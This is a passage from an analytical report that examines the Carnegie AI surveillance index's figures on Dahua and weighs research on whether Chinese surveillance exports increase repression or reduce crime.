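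Feldstein also ranked companies in a chart by the number of countries where he found them. IPVM objected that this favored companies that publicized their work, since Huawei and IBM had documented their city projects better than their rivals. Dahua was missing from the chart, although IPVM said it sold AI products in most of the world. Feldstein replied in general terms about key companies but did not address this bias.

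The objection is convincing, especially for Dahua, which sells largely through resellers and often doesn't name its customers in its case studies. The figure of six is best read as the number of countries where Feldstein found Dahua named in public documents about government AI surveillance. Dahua probably supplies such surveillance in more countries than that, but IPVM's evidence doesn't show how many, because Dahua can sell AI cameras in a country without selling them to its police.

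### Why 18 did not become 47 in a year

A year before the index appeared, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 18 of the 65 countries it assessed. Feldstein wrote that the number had "risen to forty-seven" of the same 65 in 2019, which suggests that Chinese companies entered 29 more countries in about a year.

The two counts used different rules. Freedom House, an American democracy research group, recorded events from January 2017 until it published in October 2018. Feldstein recorded any system he could document, drawing on sources as old as 2012, so his total could include equipment that had been running for years as if it were new. But he rejected Azerbaijan and Sri Lanka, which are among Freedom House's 18, for lack of verifiable data.

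Freedom House assessed five of the six countries in Dahua's entries (all but Mongolia) and put none of them among its 18. It is much more likely that the researchers looked for different things than that Dahua won its first government customers in all five countries within a year.

The figure of 47 also seems to be wrong. Feldstein's appendix lists AI surveillance from any supplier in 47 of the 65 countries, but for five of them (Canada, Colombia, Georgia, Lebanon and South Korea) it lists no Chinese company. That leaves 42, or 41 without China itself. Nobody can calculate a growth rate from the figures of 18 and 47, though some of the increase was real. Uganda, for example, was not among the 18 and later agreed to buy a US$126 million facial recognition system from Huawei.

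### The 2022 update

*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the total to 97 of 179 countries, or 54 percent. Feldstein added a category for social media surveillance, which he found in 38 countries. Part of the rise from 75 countries may come from this wider definition, since a government could now enter the index for monitoring online posts even if it used no cameras.

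The three original categories allow a fairer comparison. Between the two editions, the number of countries with safe cities rose from 56 to 64, with facial recognition from 64 to 78, and with smart policing from 52 to 69. These increases still combine new installations with older ones that researchers found after the first edition. In the description of the data, governments sometimes "have acquired" the technology and sometimes are "actively using" it. The evidence better supports acquisition, because a contract or launch ceremony proves a purchase but not daily use.

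Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* counts 52 of the 97 countries as democracies by V-Dem's classification. The essay describes the 2019 index as covering four types of surveillance, including social media monitoring, but the 2019 paper lists only three. Readers who rely on the essay could miss this change in definition.

Feldstein last revised the data in March 2022, and no later edition seems to exist. The Carnegie Endowment's map page, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still describes the 2019 version, which included 176 countries. The index therefore does not cover the AI models Dahua has added to its cameras since 2023.

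### How others have used the figures

The Associated Press story *Researchers* (2019) began by saying that a growing number of countries were "following China's lead" in using AI to track citizens. The Star's *Researchers* (2019) ran the same sentence in Malaysia. The index does not measure imitation, and Feldstein had questioned the idea of a one-way flow from China to other authoritarian states. The AP story did note that the count relied on public records and media reports and included liberal democracies such as France.

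The trade press handled the question of abuse better. Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought* noted that widespread use in democracies did not necessarily mean misuse. But it applied the 37 percent figure to "autocratic states" in general, though Feldstein had reported it only for closed autocracies. It also repeated the summary's list of four Chinese suppliers without mentioning how few countries Dahua accounted for.

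Policy writing has named Dahua without giving a count of countries. Brookings (2022), in a policy brief on surveillance exports, calls China "arguably the leading exporter of comprehensive AI surveillance systems" and names Dahua among the well-known companies in the field. That is a fair description of what Dahua offers for sale. Showing that governments have bought complete systems from Dahua would require evidence from contracts, and the index only lists the company's name in six rows.

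## Do these sales export repression? The main views and the evidence

The Carnegie index records which governments have AI surveillance. It doesn't show whether those governments would have the technology without Chinese sellers, or whether the technology made them more repressive. People who study the trade disagree on both questions, and on whether to hold China, the buyers or the companies responsible.

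### China as the source

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018*, subtitled "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism", argues that Chinese companies supply repressive governments worldwide with facial recognition and data-analysis tools, and that China promotes digital authoritarianism abroad, according to a summary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy.

Those who share this view point to low prices, loans and training. The political scientists Carter and Carter (2025) write in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* that Huawei's telecoms equipment can cost 30 percent less than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies and favourable terms from China Eximbank. *Dark Path* (2026), an analysis of the Belt and Road Initiative in El Salvador, adds that along with the equipment, China sends police advisers to partner countries and trains local forces. It says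 the surveillance is meant to monitor dissidents and control the population.

A recent report by Democrats on a US House committee similarly warns that the Chinese Communist Party wants to "export authoritarian practices abroad", according to Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's surveillance system*. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025) says more cautiously that China's new technologies "could" help it export its model of government. That caution is sensible, because *Dark Path* infers what the equipment is for largely from how China uses it at home, and a mayor in El Salvador may want it for something else.

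### The buyers' reasons

Sheena Greitens, a political scientist, starts from those other reasons. For *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), a research team searched company, government and media reports in four languages and found Chinese policing platforms in at least 80 countries. The team counted only systems that combined data from several sources for the police, which are close to safe-city systems, and excluded cities that had only bought Hikvision cameras.

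Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to have adopted a platform. The level of democracy made little difference. Greitens concluded that both Chinese supply and local demand matter, and that American warnings about China will not persuade a city official whose main problem is a high murder rate. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, makes a similar argument about Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, and objects to treating Africans as passive recipients of Chinese technology.

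In a 2022 essay, Feldstein puts more weight on the quality of the buyer's government. He identifies 67 "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic traits, and finds AI surveillance in 44 of them. Their courts, parliaments and media are often too weak to stop abuse, but campaigners still have room to resist. Their governments buy for their own reasons, such as to counter terrorism or insurgency, or because a rival has bought the same equipment. The swing states include Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Mongolia, and Dahua has documented customers in all four.

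### A duty on every seller

Access Now thinks a company must answer for foreseeable misuse wherever it is based. It relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 but which do not legally bind companies. In *What will it take for mass surveillance tech companies to respond*, the group put seven questions to suppliers in Latin America, including Dahua. It asked what they sold to which governments, through which resellers and under what contracts, what support they gave afterwards, and whether they could see the data. It also asked whether they checked a buyer's human rights record before signing, and what they did to prevent abuse.

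The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dahua Technology did not respond to allegations about sale of surveillance technology* records that Dahua did not reply to the Centre's June 2022 invitation. Dahua also ignored Access Now's later request for an interview. But Access Now quotes a reply in which Dahua said it "cannot fully control" how end users employ its technologies, so the company presumably answered one inquiry and not the others.

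Dahua Technology likewise says, in an undated statement on its American website, that it expects police to obey the law. It accepts a responsibility to design products "in ways that mitigate the risk of abuse". Access Now answers that responsibility extends along the whole chain of business relationships. Under Principle 13(b), a company must try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products even if it did not contribute to that harm.

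Access Now has the stronger argument. No company can fully control a camera after selling it, but Dahua decides whether to bid, which software to license and whether to keep supplying updates. It has less influence over sales through resellers, though it could still set conditions for them. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should try to prevent harm, which they can do without full control.

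Access Now applied the same standard to companies from other countries. France's IDEMIA denied supplying surveillance technology in Argentina, Brazil or Ecuador, but Access Now says this contradicts information from the authorities. IBM condemned mass surveillance but did not explain how it screens customers, and NEC described its principles without saying where a victim could complain. Dahua could show that it takes the duty seriously by disclosing which sales it has refused and why.

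### Would buyers have these systems without Chinese sellers?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, is the largest study of the trade. They began with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index and confirmed 313 international deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in the index and of 2,878 surveillance AI firms in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. In total, they found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China exported 250 and the United States 215.

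A simple count of exports could mislead because China exports a lot of everything. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, checking whether each pair of countries traded in each. They subtracted China's likelihood of exporting the other goods from its likelihood of exporting surveillance AI. The difference was 47 percentage points higher than the same difference for the rest of the world. No other exporter had such a large advantage in surveillance AI.

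They also divided the buyers by Polity score, a rating of political systems that runs from −10 to 10, and counted those below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. China was about 22 points more likely to export surveillance AI to these countries than to mature democracies, relative to its other advanced exports. American exports showed no such difference. Greitens found little relation between democracy and adoption, but looked at which countries had Chinese platforms, while the economists adjusted for income and distance and compared AI with other goods. Both findings can be true, because autocracies can buy more from China than their wealth would predict without standing out in a list of customers.

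The study's averages for the world's 100 largest economies are more useful for judging what would happen without China.

| Average number of deals per buying country | All sellers | China | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

China accounts for about a quarter of the deals with weak democracies and autocracies, and countries other than China and the United States account for nearly two thirds. Most of these governments evidently had suppliers outside China to choose from. But the study counts each deal once, whether it covers a whole capital or a single building, and it includes sales to private firms. It has contract values for only about 5 percent of the deals. The averages may also overstate the choice available to a poor government that needs a loan.

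Beraja and colleagues also tested whether Chinese money mattered. Countries that received more Chinese aid were not reliably more likely to import China's surveillance AI, and adjusting for aid hardly changed the tilt of exports towards autocracies. This is evidence against loans as the general explanation, though they clearly mattered in some projects. In the Philippines, for example, a loan from China Eximbank was to cover 94 percent of the cost of a 12,000-camera system that Huawei would help build.

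#### What happens when buyers face unrest

The economists also followed each country from year to year. Among weak democracies and autocracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in political unrest was associated with a 7-percentage-point increase in the chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that same year. Adjusting for national trends, trade and income raised the estimate to nearly 10 points. They found no such increase in the two years before the unrest, in mature democracies, or in imports of American surveillance AI.

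This fits the idea that governments turn to Chinese surveillance when they feel threatened, but the result is fragile. The 7-point figure is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the adjusted figure only just is. The measure of unrest comes from an automated database of news reports and includes disapproval, demands and investigations as well as protests. Contracts also take months to negotiate, so some deals signed in a turbulent year must have been under discussion before the unrest began.

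These results cover Chinese vendors in general, presumably including Dahua, but the main ones don't distinguish between companies. To find out what buyers would do without Chinese sellers, researchers could study governments that suddenly lost access to them, through sanctions or a cancelled loan, and count how many bought an equivalent system elsewhere. If most did within a few years, restricting Dahua's exports would mainly change which company supplies the cameras.

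### Do the systems increase repression?

Governments that buy surveillance systems may already be more likely to increase repression than those that don't, so comparing the two groups can exaggerate the effect of the equipment. This is known as the selection problem. For example, a president who expects to lose the next election might buy a safe-city system, jail two editors and ban rallies in the same year. Repression would rise after the purchase, but it would have risen without the cameras, because the fear of losing caused all three decisions.

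Beraja and colleagues found that election quality declined in weak democracies and autocracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. But the decline was about as large, though less certain, with surveillance AI from the United States. They suggest that a government's effort to tighten control may explain both the imports and the decline. They also report that only 1 of 21 countries with above-median imports of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with fewer imports. With so few transitions, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

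Carter and Carter try to separate the effect of buying surveillance technology from differences in which governments choose to buy it. They used records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about US$1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each buyer, they used a generalised synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the purchase. This method finds trends shared by countries without Huawei projects, measures how closely the buyer followed those trends before its purchase, and uses this to project the buyer's path afterward. The estimated effect is the difference between what actually happened and the projection.

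In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all increased after a Huawei project, by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about a tenth of that gap. Democracies showed no clear or consistent effect, and further tests suggested that active civil societies, working courts and free media offer some protection. Neither the general growth of internet access nor Chinese aid or arms produced the same results.

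This is better evidence of an effect than a comparison of buyers with non-buyers, but it doesn't completely remove the selection problem. If a ruler decides on a crackdown and orders the equipment in the same month, the country's earlier trend wouldn't predict either. Carter and Carter adjust for protests, coups and elections, which helps, but no study can adjust for a decision made in private. The measures of repression are also experts' ratings rather than counts of arrests.

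A bigger difficulty for Dahua is that all four measures concern the internet, and communications projects make up about 90 percent of the value of the Huawei contracts. Carter and Carter argue that Huawei is a good stand-in for other Chinese vendors because its systems often contain their products, and they mention Dahua cameras in safe cities. That is a reason to suspect similar effects, but a company that builds a national network can give a government powers that a camera maker cannot. The study shows that Chinese technology can strengthen digital repression where institutions are weak, but it doesn't measure the effects of street cameras.

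Research within China examines surveillance and policing more directly. Xu (2020) compared changes in Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems with changes over the same period in counties that had not yet adopted them. Surveillance led to more arrests of political activists and more spending on public security, while spending on public services fell. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its opponents no longer needs to buy everyone's loyalty. The comparison is persuasive because all the counties have the same national rulers, but the findings may not apply to foreign buyers, few of which have a police force as large or as well organised as China's.

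*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis on Chinese surveillance exports and protest, argues that earlier research substantially overstates how far China exports digital repression. It uses the same news database as Beraja and colleagues, so the disagreement is partly about how to interpret the same events.

A study like Xu's in a country that bought from Dahua would be far more informative than another global comparison. It would need the date each district's cameras and recognition software started working, and local records of searches and arrests. Ideally, the order in which districts got the system would have depended on something unrelated to politics, such as delayed deliveries. If arrests of activists rose in each district only after its system started, the equipment would be the likely cause.

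### Do the systems reduce crime?

Buyers usually justify a safe city by promising less crime. The Philippine project's targets were a 15 percent cut in crime and a 25 percent improvement in police response. Greitens wrote in 2020 that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China was "thin to nonexistent".

Feldstein cites Lahore, Pakistan's second-largest city, where the government installed 8,000 cameras in 2016. Over the next several years, total crime in Punjab, the surrounding province, rose or stayed flat. The provincial total can't show whether the cameras worked, because Lahore has only about a tenth of Punjab's population. If Lahore also had a tenth of the crime, and the cameras cut crime there by 20 percent while it rose 5 percent elsewhere, the provincial total would still have risen by 2.5 percent.

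Even figures for Lahore alone would be ambiguous. Crime might have risen faster without the cameras. Recorded crime might also have risen because the cameras detected more offences or because victims reported more, expecting a better police response. Comparing similar streets with and without cameras would give better evidence.

Elsewhere, governments struggled to get the systems working at all. Feldstein reports that a smart city project in Kenya had barely started after 13 years of legal and logistical trouble. People he spoke to in the Philippines called the government's Chinese surveillance technology "security theater", meant to intimidate but with little effect on safety. His examples fit the Institute of Development Studies' finding that there was no compelling evidence such systems had reduced crime or terrorism in 11 African countries.

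Most of this evidence concerns Huawei, which built the Lahore system, or Chinese vendors in general. None of it tests Dahua's software. The systems could still do harm even if they did little to reduce crime. Police need reliable alerts to catch a thief in a crowd, but a single photograph may be enough to identify a known activist. Greitens points out that the same system can improve public safety and help a government target its opponents.

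### Does Beijing direct the sales?

The Chinese state takes an interest in the business. The Philippines agreed to its Huawei system during President Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, in one of 29 agreements between the two governments. In *China, Regime Security, and Authoritarian Collaboration*, testimony published by the Carnegie Endowment, Greitens (2025) describes China as an emerging provider of security to other countries, using different tools from the United States. According to a later count on the web page announcing *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), a Strauss Center report that Greitens co-wrote, China has signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006.

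Police agreements could help Chinese companies find customers, but they don't show that officials choose those customers. Commercial motives explain much of the pattern. Carter and Carter find that Huawei's projects went mainly to populous countries, which are attractive markets, and to poorer ones, where low prices matter more. Type of government made no difference once they adjusted for such factors. Countries that already received Chinese aid were more likely to get a project, either because the Chinese state directed Huawei there or because Huawei followed contacts its government had made; the finding is consistent with both.

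The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) describes an interplay between Chinese strategy and local politics, which is more plausible than either extreme. A company can seek profit in markets that its government has made profitable through loans and diplomacy. Beraja and colleagues consider it possible that Beijing implicitly subsidises exports to autocracies, but they have no data to test this.

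There is little evidence about Dahua itself. The company says it does "not make policy for any country" and exists to serve its shareholders, a minority of which are state-owned firms. It also says it has never been asked to share a foreign customer's data with anyone in China and would refuse if asked. That promise is hard to rely on because, as Greitens notes, China's 2017 National Intelligence Law would give the government access to any user data a Chinese company held. Whether the government can get that data is a separate question from how buyers are chosen.

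Dahua's prices and financing in each country would be the best evidence of whether Beijing directs its exports. If the company sold at a loss mainly to governments that Beijing was courting, and a state bank covered the difference, that would point to state direction. Similar profit margins in countries friendly and unfriendly to Beijing would suggest that Dahua acts as an ordinary exporter.
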